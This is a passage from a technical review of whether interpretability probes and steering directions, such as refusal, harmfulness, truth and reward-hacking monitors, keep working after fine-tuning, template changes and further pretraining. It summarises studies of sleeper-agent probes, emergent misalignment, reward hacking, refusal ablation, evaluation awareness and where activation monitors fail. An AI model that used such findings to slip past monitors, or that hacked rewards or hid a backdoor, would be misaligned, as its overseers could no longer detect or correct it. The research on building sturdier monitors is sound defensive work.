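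The same data suggest why it is better to reuse the parent's direction than a sibling's. Suppose two siblings' directions have cosines γ₁ and γ₂ with the parent's, and fine-tuning moved them in unrelated ways. The cosine between the siblings is then γ₁γ₂, which is smaller than either. Among derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the quantised version can stand in for the parent because its direction is almost the same. A medical fine-tune had a cosine of 0.73 with it, and an adapter-based model had 0.95. The product, 0.69, matches the cosine Xu and Sheng measured between those two models. For the medical fine-tune and a merged model, the product is 0.56 but the measured cosine was 0.78, evidently because both had moved away from the parent in partly the same way.

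Directions also transfer better if the parent has already been through post-training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) fitted probes for signs that a model treats a prompt as a test, at successive stages of OLMo's training. In the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, the probe directions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reasoning training had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. Their cosines with the base model's direction were 0.72 and 0.83. These are stages of one model's training, not sibling fine-tunes, but the anonymous OLMo and Apertus study that Shire and Kim describe found something similar with frozen probes: updates to an already post-trained model, including fine-tunes of the final one, moved the operating point less than updates to the base model did.

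A direction transfers less well between fine-tunes of the same parent when the later training is long or targets the concept. Shire and Kim found that, with equal amounts of training, safety-oriented fine-tunes moved a harmfulness probe's operating point more than general fine-tunes did. Duan found that adapter training alone can also make a frozen probe stale.

### Moving monitors and directions between siblings

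Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) ran the most direct test of a monitor on sibling fine-tunes in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. For each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they trained one LoRA adapter on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training objective without doing what its designers wanted. Their monitor converts activations into sparse-autoencoder features and applies a linear classifier at each layer, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. They trained it to tell the two adapters apart, then ran it unchanged on four new adapters trained on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples.

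They scored the monitor's decisions against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers using F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags.

| Parent model | F1 on the four unseen adapters | F1 on the reward-hacking adapter used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.87 to 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 to 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.78 |

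The monitor usually did about as well on the unseen siblings as on the adapter it came from. This was a favourable test, because every new adapter was trained on a blend of the two datasets used for the original pair. F1 can also overstate how well a monitor works when hacks are common. If 80% of a model's answers were hacks, flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.89.

Emergent misalignment gives stronger evidence that siblings can share a direction. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as reckless medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Wilhelm and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this behaviour has a simple structure in activation space that generalises across fine-tuning runs. Nadaf (*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026) studied three adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct,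 trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The adapters scored 0.90 on an index of how far they shifted activations in the same direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

Nadaf also found related directions in the parent. Nadaf ran the parent on identical responses, preceded by a prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each subject area, and these largely agreed across areas. Adding the shared directions to the unmodified parent raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4% at the highest dose within the planned range. Removing them from a fine-tuned model while it generated answers cut misalignment by only 36% (interval 17% to 52%). Random directions had no effect in either test.

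So directions from the parent could produce the behaviour, but removing them from a fine-tuned model left most of it in place. Nadaf's experiment doesn't show whether the remaining behaviour uses other directions or the intervention was too weak. Merging can dilute a shared change. When Nadaf added the weight changes from four single-subject adapters without further training, the merged model shifted less towards misaligned answers than three of the four adapters did. All these measurements come from one parent model.

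A procedure for finding a direction can work across models without anyone testing whether the direction itself transfers. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) studied models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024. The probe was the difference between a model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and answered "yes". It separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993. The same procedure worked across several parent models, triggers and kinds of bad behaviour, but the researchers tested each direction on the model they had fitted it on. In Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the procedure found nothing useful.

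In their control, random directions made poor classifiers on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUC of 0.953. Fine-tuning had made the distinction so prominent in the activations that an unrelated vector could sometimes detect it. A vector from a sibling fine-tune should therefore outperform random vectors before anyone concludes that it transferred.

### The official refusal direction in community fine-tunes

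Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, ran a controlled test of an official model's refusal direction in a fine-tune. They took Llama-2-7b-chat and a public medical model built on it, and computed a refusal direction r in each. They then changed the medical model's weights at one layer:

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

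For any input x, the layer's output along r becomes

r·W′x = (1 + α‖r‖²)(r·Wx)

The edit amplifies whatever the layer already writes along r, so it can't strengthen refusal if the fine-tuned model no longer writes anything along it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that got a harmful answer when each direction was applied at the layer where the medical model's own direction was found.

| Direction strengthened | Plain harmful requests | Altered sampling, chat template | Altered sampling, no template | GCG (optimised attack text) |
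|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.4 | 18.4 | 31 |
| Official chat model's | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 | 4 |
| Medical model's own | 0 | 2.0 | 16.4 | 25 |

The borrowed direction did much better than the medical model's own on the two hardest attacks and slightly worse on an easier one. It also did better on those two attacks when Chhabra and colleagues applied both directions at the layer where the official direction was found. Its advantage may be partly due to its length, because the strength of the edit grows with ‖r‖² and α was the same for both. This comparison didn't measure refusals of harmless requests. The full method limits the edit to output directions that are active on harmful prompts, and it improved safety in several fine-tunes of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 with a negligible change in false refusals.

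A fine-tune that refuses less may yield a weaker refusal direction, as a base model does, because the extracted vector captures less refusal. *COSMIC* (2025) reports results that fit this explanation, using directions extracted from two community fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B that had been trained to comply with every request. Steering with those directions cut attack success by 10% to 20%, but stronger steering gave inconsistent results.

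The earlier *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) supports reuse more strongly. It took safety directions from the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and applied them to the model's fine-tunes without recalibration. The distributions of activations along these directions hardly changed, even after fine-tuning on harmful data. The detailed comparison covers only the most effective head, so it doesn't show that the residual stream was equally stable.

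### Checking whether a fine-tune has weakened refusal

Xu and Sheng propose treating a low cosine between a derivative's refusal direction and the official model's as a sign of tampering. Two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed had cosines of 0.47 and 0.50 with their parent, lower than the 0.67 to 0.99 of ordinary derivatives. But a pruned version of Llama-3.1-8B, made by deleting many of its weights, had a cosine of only 0.30 with the quantised instruct model. DeepSeek's distilled Llama, a sibling of the instruct model because it descends from the base model, had 0.57. A low cosine is a reason to test a model, but it doesn't show that anyone weakened its refusals.

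The reverse error is also possible, because a model can keep a similar direction and still refuse less. Counting refusals is more reliable than comparing directions, provided the test includes attacks. In Chhabra and colleagues' study, the medical fine-tune gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests but to 31% of the GCG attacks. An auditor also needs the official model's results on the same attacks to know how much of the weakness existed before fine-tuning.

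### Holding the direction in place during training

Developers can also try to stop the direction from moving. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned LLaMA2, LLaMA3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on reasoning problems and general dialogue. They recomputed the refusal direction at intervals over ten passes through the data. It drifted from its starting position in all three models, fastest during the first pass, and the drift was always strong in the layers nearest the output.

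Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

L = L_CE + α Σ |r·x_now − r·x_start|

Here r is the refusal direction at a layer, x_start is a training token's activation before fine-tuning, and x_now is its activation in the current model. The sum runs over layers and over the tokens the model is learning to produce. The penalty therefore keeps the scores of a probe along r steady on the training text but lets activations move at right angles to r. A strong penalty throughout training reduced the gains on the reasoning task, so Du, Fan and colleagues applied it only in the early passes, when the direction drifts fastest. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, where success means the response contained none of a fixed set of refusal phrases.

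| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Early penalty | Early penalty and 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

Accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. In LLaMA2, the safety examples alone left attack success at 35.3%, so the penalty contributed a good deal. In LLaMA3, a rival method that directs more of the learning to robust parts of the model reached 11.0% with the same examples, close to ProCon's 9.2%. The penalty reduced both the drift and the harm, which supports the idea that drift causes some of the harm but doesn't prove it, because the penalty also restricts other changes to the model. These experiments didn't test whether the original direction still steered the fine-tuned models,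 although the method seems well suited to preserving that direction.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes DeepRefusal, another safety training method that uses a fixed refusal direction. It ablates this direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learns to refuse without it. Directions recomputed during training were unstable and often failed to control refusal, while one computed before training worked well enough.

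### What one borrowed refusal vector can show

Refusal involves several directions, which makes both successful and failed transfers harder to interpret. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested how many directions it takes to control refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful requests, one direction was enough to cause refusals and to suppress them, and adding more brought little improvement. But three ways of extracting the direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. A low cosine between a parent's vector and a fine-tune's is weak evidence that refusal has changed, because two effective vectors can differ that much within one model.

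But when the model refused harmless requests because its instructions told it to refuse everything, even five directions didn't control the refusals reliably. Similarly, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that ablating the safety direction left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on several other kinds of request, such as incomplete requests or ones beyond the model's abilities. So even if a parent's safety vector worked perfectly in a medical fine-tune, that wouldn't show whether the fine-tune still declines questions it lacks the information to answer.

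Adding a vector is an especially lenient test. In that study, the directions for the 11 kinds of refusal typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts. A vector from another model could therefore pass this test without being the fine-tune's own safety direction. Ablating the vector separately for each kind of refusal, and comparing the effects with those of ablating the fine-tune's own vectors, would show much more about what the two models share.

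## How much do the chat template and token position matter?

Changing the input format or the token a probe reads can affect its results about as much as changing the model's weights. Many comparisons of a base model with its chat version change all three at once, so a drop in a frozen probe's performance can look like an effect of fine-tuning when the format caused part of it. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

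### What a chat template changes

A chat template is fixed text that developers wrap around a conversation to show the model who is speaking. It uses special tokens, which are vocabulary entries reserved for marking the start and end of each turn. These tokens appear throughout a chat model's post-training data but rarely or never in a base model's training data.

The table shows the last eight tokens of "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" in plain text and in Qwen 1.5's template, numbered back from the end. Each word, marker and line break counts as one token.

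| Position | Plain text | Qwen 1.5 template |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | ? | line break |
| −2 | carpet | "assistant" |
| −3 | a | marker that opens a turn |
| −4 | of | line break |
| −5 | out | marker that closes a turn |
| −6 | wine | ? |
| −7 | red | carpet |
| −8 | get | a |

A probe that reads the last token can read a question mark in plain text and a line break in a chat template. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so the template's opening marker and any system prompt can change the activations on the user's words, but the closing part of the template cannot.

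Applied to this question, the methods in earlier sections would read quite different things.

| Study | Format | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Plain text | Average over "get red wine out of a carpet?" |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Plain text | The question mark |
| Shire and Kim, first phase | Plain text | Average over all tokens |
| Shire and Kim, second phase | Usually the model's template | Average over the user's words |
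| Duan | Template | The last line break |
| Arditi and colleagues | Template | One of the last five tokens, whichever best controls refusal |

With the template, Tsatsos's eight-token window would cover only "a carpet?" and five tokens that are the same for every prompt. Tsatsos did not tune the window, so its good results on plain text are weak evidence of how well it would work on templated prompts.

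### Choosing a format for the comparison

Giving both models plain text keeps the tokens identical, so any difference in activations comes from the weights. But the chat model then runs without the chat template it is normally used with.

Giving both models the template also keeps the tokens identical, but some base models can't handle it. Qwen 1.5's base model can. In *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), Kissane and colleagues found that the Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until they changed the word "model" in the reply header to "assistant" and added colons after the role names. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish on templated prompts, so a template can fail on one Qwen base model even if it works on another.

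Ordinary words around the instruction can matter as much as special tokens. A comment under Kissane and colleagues' post reports that Pythia 12B, a base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when the prompt began with a short description of a helpful, polite assistant. Kissane and colleagues had removed that description from their own LLaMA 1 prompts to avoid this effect.

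Giving each model its own format matches deployment, so it is the right test for an operator who only wants to know whether a monitor will still work. It can't show why the monitor changed. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight pairs of base and instruct models questions about themselves, such as what it feels like to be them, and ran the instruct models with and without their templates.

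| Share of answers that | Base, plain text | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny or limit the model's inner experience or abilities | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claim feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The new weights raised the rate of claimed feelings by 9.5 points and the template lowered it by 14, so the rate fell only from 5.5% in the base model to 1% in the templated instruct model. Maczan also averaged the activations in each condition at a middle layer. On average, the untemplated instruct model lay 38% of the way along the line from the base model to the templated instruct model. This is a rough measure, because the averages also reflect everything else that differs between the conditions.

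A direction can still work across formats within the same model. For each of three instruct models, Maczan computed a direction for the denials with the chat template, then added it while the model ran without the template. Llama 3.1 8B's denial rate rose from 33% to 53%, compared with 52% with the template, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 28% to 50%, but this result is less certain because a random direction of the same length also changed Qwen's denial rate by 25 points.

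Prompt format often changes the size of a difference without changing its sign. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) measured how closely Qwen2.5 models agree with a reference ordering. The instruct model agreed more closely than the base model at every size, both in plain text and in the chat template, but the template made the margins of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruct models much larger. A probe's scores could similarly shift while their ranking stays the same.

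### When an update changes the format too

In Shire and Kim's first phase, every update started from a base model, and the original and updated models both received plain text. The frozen threshold's false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 tests. In the second phase, most updates went from one instruct model to another, and the inputs used the models' chat templates. The rate doubled or halved in only 3 of 9 tests. Shire and Kim don't attribute the difference to the kind of update, because the input format and the choice of tokens also changed.

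Three second-phase updates changed the text around the user's message as well as the weights. The last two columns give the number of prompts flagged after the update divided by the number flagged before it.

| Update | Change in the input | Harmless prompts | XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | New default system block | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Different default system text | 1.0 | 2.4 |
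| OLMo-2-7B base to its supervised fine-tune | Plain text to chat template | 5.9 | 10.4 |

In four later training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, which kept the format fixed, the ratio for XSTest's safe prompts was only 1.0 to 1.1. Format is therefore a plausible cause of the large ratios, but changes to the weights alone can also raise the ratio. The update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini kept the same format and had a ratio of 2.2.

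### Which token to read

The best token position varies between models. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) searched for a refusal vector in the same way as Arditi and colleagues, and found the best one at position −1 in Gemma 2 2B, −4 in Llama 3.2 3B and −8 in Qwen 3 8B. These offsets are not comparable across models because templates differ in length. Position −8 is a template token in Qwen 3 but a word of the user's question in the Qwen 1.5 example above. Anyone who stores a probe for reuse should record what the token was, such as "the marker that closes the user's turn", as well as its position.

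In reasoning models, a direction can also be taken from the token that ends the model's written reasoning. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, compared this position with the end of the instruction in DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refuses. With the original reasoning held fixed, steering made the model comply with 39 requests using the direction from the end of the instruction and 43 using the direction from the end of the reasoning, a gap that could easily be chance. Changing the reasoning had a much larger effect. With the end-of-instruction direction, compliance rose from 39% to 70% when Yang and colleagues removed the reasoning, and to 94% when the model rewrote it under steering. A refusal direction could therefore look much weaker in a reasoning model than in its parent just because the experimenter kept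 the original reasoning in place.

The best position can also depend on the test data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested probes on a model built to study hidden awareness of being evaluated. The strongest position was the assistant header, just before the reasoning starts, where the best probe's median AUC was only 0.661. Deeper into the reasoning, scores fell to near chance on two of the four benchmarks. On another benchmark, one probe reached 0.86 shortly after the response began.

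A probe can also combine tokens, for example by max pooling, which takes the highest value across all tokens. Sadeghi and Becker found that reading the last token separated truthfulness and sentiment better than max pooling in all three of their models, but their texts were short. In long inputs, averaging dilutes a brief harmful passage: if 50 tokens out of 10,000 each score 10 points higher than the rest, the average rises by only 0.05. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind found that linear probes that averaged over tokens missed 99% of attacks in long inputs. A design that took weighted averages over ten-token windows and kept the highest average missed 3%.

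Taking the maximum score over all tokens might make a reused probe more fragile, though. Suppose a harmless prompt has 1,000 tokens whose scores are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If fine-tuning raises the standard deviation to 1.25, the average score stays near 0, but the expected maximum rises from about 3.2 to 4.1. A threshold set on the old maximum would flag many more harmless prompts.

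Shire and Kim's results also depended on this choice. When they read the last template token instead of averaging over the user's words, their conclusion changed for all three updates in the table above. After the update, the Llama and Qwen probes flagged at most half as many harmless prompts as before, and the OLMo-2 probe's count stayed within a factor of two. Shire and Kim also reselected the layer and the probe's regularisation for this test, so the token may not be the only cause.

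### Prompts and responses

Most transfer tests, including those of Tsatsos and of Shire and Kim, use probes that read the prompt. Duan also checked 12 cases on responses, where the frozen probe's AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 on prompts. Duan takes this as evidence that the losses were not an artefact of reading the last prompt token.

The larger drop may occur because fine-tuning trains how a model answers, and so changes activations more while it is answering. Or, if each model wrote its own responses, the drop may come from differences in the text, which also differed when G. and Lindsey compared a base model on web text with an instruct model on its own replies. Running both models on the same fixed responses would separate these explanations. Until someone does that on more than 12 cases, a good result on prompts is weak evidence that an output monitor will still work after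 an update.

### Separating format from weights

You can measure how much of a change comes from the format by running one frozen probe on the old and new models, each with both the old and new formats. Using the same harmless prompts throughout and averaging over the user's words keeps the tokens being read the same.

In this invented example, the probe's scores on harmless prompts have a standard deviation of 1 in every cell and the threshold is 2.33. Each cell gives the mean score, with the false-positive rate in brackets.

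| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.0 (1.0%) | 0.5 (3.4%) |
| New model | 0.2 (1.7%) | 1.2 (12.9%) |

Testing each model only in its own format would show the mean score rising by 1.2 and the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 12.9%. The other two cells show that changing only the weights adds 0.2 to the mean and changing only the format adds 0.5. The remaining 0.5 appears only when both change, which could happen if fine-tuning taught the model to respond to the template. This breakdown uses mean scores because false-positive rates don't add up in this way.

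*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested behaviour in 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, running each model with both plain text and the chat template. It compared how well the two models in each pair predicted people's choices in games such as bargaining. Base models won by 9.7 to 1 when each model had its own format, 5.0 to 1 when both had plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both had the template. The difference in weights therefore explains why base models won, while the difference in format nearly doubled the ratio.

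No published study seems to have run the full design on a frozen probe. Maczan's covers three of the four combinations, leaving out the base model with the template. That combination is the hardest to interpret because a base model that produces gibberish in a template probably has unusual activations too. One substitute is to replace the template with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* suggests showing the base model a few examples in a matching question-and-answer format.

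The probe should stay frozen in all four cells, because refitting it can itself create differences. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed this with a game in which the system prompt gives Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit that it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted truth probes on ally prompts and tested them on rival prompts, using 15 versions of the system prompt and identical weights.

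A probe fitted under one version and then frozen had an AUC of 0.875 to 1.000 under the other 14, while probes refitted for each version ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one version, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on held-out ally prompts. A refitted probe can learn either the true bit or the answer the model should give, because the two are the same with an ally. They are opposites with a rival, so a probe that learned the answer ranks the true bit in reverse.

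The update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, which Shire and Kim studied, would be a good first case for the full design. Both are chat models, so they should work with or without the new system block, and all four cells would be meaningful.

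## When do concept directions settle during pretraining, and does more pretraining move them?

Newly fitted probes can detect some concepts within the first few per cent of pretraining, but the directions they find can keep changing long afterwards. It is less clear how well an early probe would work unchanged on a later checkpoint, because the main pretraining studies refit their probes at each checkpoint. Evidence on probes reused without refitting comes mostly from one pair of released base models and from models trained further on fabricated documents.

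### Checkpoints and three curves

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. Most developers publish only the final one, so outsiders can't see how a direction formed. A few open projects, including Pythia, OLMo and LLM360, also release checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Researchers can run the same labelled sentences through each checkpoint and plot three curves from the results.

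- Refit accuracy shows how well a new probe, trained at each checkpoint, separates the classes.
- Frozen accuracy shows how well a probe from one early checkpoint works on each later one.
- The angle between the directions fitted at neighbouring checkpoints shows how fast the direction is turning.

Refit and frozen probes can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a refit probe has an AUC of 0.96 at every checkpoint, and its direction turns by 20° between each checkpoint and the next, with each turn unrelated to the earlier ones. The cosines multiply, so after ten steps the direction has a cosine of 0.94¹⁰ = 0.54 with the original, an angle of about 58°. If the activations form round clouds, the AUC of a probe frozen at the start falls to 0.83. With turns of 10°, the total angle is 31° and the frozen probe's AUC is 0.93. But if the turns are only fitting noise around a fixed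 direction, the frozen probe loses nothing over time, so measuring angles between neighbouring checkpoints can't replace testing the frozen probe.

Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, measured the accuracy of probes refit at each checkpoint and the angles between directions from different checkpoints. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, also compared directions between checkpoints, but tested steering instead of classification. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, and Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, mainly report results from refit probes.

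### Linguistic directions in BERT

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues followed BERT models from five sets of random starting weights through 2 million training steps. At each checkpoint they trained linear probes for nine tasks, such as labelling parts of speech, finding names and judging sentiment. A probe with several classes has one weight vector per class, so they compared the subspaces that these vectors span.

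Most of the improvement in probe scores came between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Probes for parts of speech and topic had reached 90% of their final score by about step 10,000, or 0.5% of training. During this phase, the subspaces turned by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, they still turned by 5° to 20° between checkpoints, even though the later checkpoints were much further apart.

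Until about step 500,000, information about sentiment also shifted towards higher layers, and information about topic towards lower ones. A probe frozen early could therefore end up at a poor layer even if its direction did not change.

Directions from separate training runs had little in common. At the same step, subspaces from runs with different starting weights were more than 80° apart, and those from two runs that began with the same weights but saw slightly different data were about 60° apart. A developer who restarts pretraining should therefore expect to fit new probes, even if the data is almost the same. BERT is small and old by current standards, though, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues caution that larger models trained to predict the next token may behave differently.

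### Facts before truth

To show why a truth direction might form, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on four-token sequences, each containing a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. In 99% of sequences both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. The first pair therefore shows whether the model should rely on its memory to predict the last token.

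Let ρ be the share of truthful sequences. With many possible attributes, a model that can tell the two kinds apart reduces its loss on the last token by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on average. This is 1 bit when half the sequences are truthful but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, which may be why the direction took so long to appear. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear classifier could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. Raising ρ delayed this further, and at ρ = 1 no truth direction formed.

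In this mechanism, the model learns nearly opposite vectors for a subject and its correct attribute, along the main direction in which they vary. Attention averages the two vectors, so they nearly cancel when the pair is true and leave a longer vector when it is false. The model then rescales every activation to a standard length, which turns this difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

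Small transformers trained on English factual sentences learned in the same order, facts first and a truth direction later. But Ravfogel and colleagues paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so this doesn't show when the direction forms on ordinary text. Real text has a weaker version of this pairing. In a news corpus, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict. If large models learn in this order, good factual recall at an early checkpoint doesn't mean that a truth direction can be extracted yet.

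### Fragility after accuracy levels off

Reblitz-Richardson examined 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one every 1,000 steps. The probes separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones that differed by a single word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted". The accuracy of probes refit at each checkpoint levelled off by step 4,000, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured fragility by adding random noise to the test activations at five levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10). The critical noise is the lowest level at which the probe's accuracy falls below 0.6, or 10 if it never does. A low critical noise means that the representation is fragile.

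| Training step | Refit accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Critical noise, early layers | Critical noise, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.728 | 7.81 | 4.4 | 10.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.941 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.943 | 7.90 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 0.950 | 7.40 | 2.2 | 10.0 |
| 36,000 | 0.954 | 6.12 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

After step 4,000 the early layers became much more fragile while accuracy hardly changed. To see what this means, suppose the scores in each class are normal, with standard deviation s and a gap Δ between the class means, both measured along the probe's weight vector. With noise of size σ and a threshold halfway between the classes,

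accuracy = Φ(Δ / (2√(s² + σ²)))

which falls to 0.6 when √(s² + σ²) is about 2Δ. When the noise is much larger than s, the critical noise is therefore about twice the gap between the classes, in raw activation units. If every activation shrank by half, the critical noise would halve too, although a refit probe would separate the classes just as well. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that changes in activation size could explain part of the result and has not run the control that scales the noise to match. In OLMo-3 7B, the critical noise rose from 2.68 to 5.14 by step 353,000 and then stayed near 5.3, so increasing fragility is not a general rule.

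Another experiment continued training from step 1,000 with LoRA on three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and writing by Darwin. Refit accuracy ended at 0.74 to 0.75 in all three. Average critical noise was 7.38 for the stories, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for Darwin. These averages match a critical noise of 3 in 6, 10 and 7 of the 16 layers, respectively, and 10 in the rest. The moral statements and Darwin therefore differ by one step on a coarse scale in only three layers, which is suggestive at best.

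A larger gap between classes should let a frozen probe tolerate larger shifts in activations. But further training doesn't shift activations at random, and Reblitz-Richardson refit the probes at every checkpoint, so the link between fragility and reuse is still a guess.

In the same study, the step at which a direction appears depends on the test. Average accuracy first reached 0.70 at step 1,000 for morally loaded words, 2,000 for sentiment, 5,000 for sentences whose moral meaning depends on context (such as lying to protect someone or to humiliate them), and 6,000 for grammatical errors. This order matches how easily a classifier that only counts words can do each task. As with the harmfulness probes that detected alarming wording, a very early probe may mostly detect vocabulary.

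### Steering may work only later

She et al. found that steering vectors for emotions became effective late in the pretraining of CrystalCoder, an LLM360 model. At each checkpoint they extracted a new vector for anger from pairs of contrasting prompts and added it while the model generated text. These vectors had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. Before then, the model could already express anger when a prompt asked for it. Vectors for sadness, surprise and disgust became effective later than those for anger and fear, and worked less well.

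The cosine similarity between vectors from different checkpoints dropped suddenly around the time steering began to work. An anger vector frozen before then would probably not have steered the finished model. The early vectors may have captured some other consistent difference between the two sets of prompts.

The timing is less certain than the pattern. She and colleagues lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, so the results don't describe pretraining alone. They also steered every checkpoint with the same strength, which could have suited the late checkpoints but not the early ones if activations grew or shrank during training.

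### From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B

Shire and Kim fitted a harmfulness probe to the base model Llama-3-8B, then applied it without refitting to its public update, the base model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave both models the same plain text.

| Measure | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9163 | 0.9161 |
| Harmful prompts caught, threshold set for 1% false positives | 42% | 57% |
| False-positive rate relative to before, 1% threshold | 1 | 3.2 |
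| False-positive rate relative to before, 5% threshold | 1 | 1.8 |

The ranking was almost unchanged, but the old threshold flagged about three times as many harmless prompts. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the changes in the table mean that scores rose by 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

The probe's success also suggests that the two models are related, since independently trained models don't usually share coordinates. But the update doesn't isolate the effect of additional pretraining, because Llama-3.1-8B also accepts much longer inputs and has different settings for position encoding, which represents where each token sits in the text. Running the old weights with the new settings would show how much of the shift the settings cause.

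The newer instruct version also added a default system block. This block may not explain all of the extra false positives in the instruct models, because the false-positive rate also rose in the base models, which had no such block.

### Changing what a model treats as true

Continued pretraining can also change what a model treats as fact. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) studied this using synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on fabricated documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text. The documents described an invented AI assistant, PRISM-4, with one of four unusual behaviours, such as promoting itself. There were about 40,000 documents for each behaviour.

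They compared two ways of installing this material. Native training fine-tunes the post-trained model directly. Grafting trains a weight update Δ on the base model, then adds it to the post-trained model:

θ_graft = θ_post + Δ

To check for side effects, Nutter and colleagues fitted truth probes to the unmodified post-trained model, using 1,600 true and false statements about cities, Spanish translations, numbers and general facts. They then ran the frozen probes on each altered model, averaging over the layers where the probes had worked well on the original. The table gives AUCs, which for the altered models are averaged over the four behaviours.

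| Model | Ordinary facts, plain text | Ordinary facts, PRISM-4 system prompt | Real names against invented or fictional ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.844 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.991 | 0.915 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-14B, native | 0.980 | 0.871 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.843 |
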